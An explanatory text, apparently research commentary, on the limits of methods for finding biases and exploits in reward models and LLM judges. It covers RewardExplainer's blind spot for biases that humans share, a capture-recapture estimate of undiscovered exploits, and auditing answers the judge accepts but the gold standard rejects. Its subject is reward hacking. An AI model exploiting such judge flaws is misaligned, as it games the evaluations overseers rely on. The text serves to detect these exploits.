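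RewardExplainer keeps an explanation only when the human label disagrees with the reward model, so it can miss biases that people share with the model. If annotators and the model both fall for the same persuasive misconception, RewardExplainer discards the explanation. The sample was also small enough to miss rare biases. A random sample of 50 pairs has about a 36% chance of containing no example of a bias that affects 2% of pairs.

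Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ exploits, with $m$ in common, the corresponding estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two searches can overlap heavily even when many exploits remain to be found. Suppose a judge has 10 exploits that are easy to describe and 40 that neither search can express. If each search independently finds 8 of the easy ones, they will have 6.4 in common on average. With that overlap, the formula gives an estimate of 10 exploits and misses the other 40. Shared hints or a shared language model would increase the overlap and could lower the estimate further.

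A better check starts with the judge's errors instead of known patterns. Researchers can collect every answer that the judge accepts and the gold standard rejects, remove those that match a known exploit, and examine the rest. If few remain across new policies and judges, the list of known exploits may be nearly complete for that task. If many remain, researchers can look for further patterns among them, although some will be noise.

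This method would work well on Lyu and colleagues' mathematics problems because they already have a program that checks final answers independently of their pattern detectors. It is less reliable for essays or advice, where the gold standard is often another language model, because an answer that fools both models would never enter the collection.
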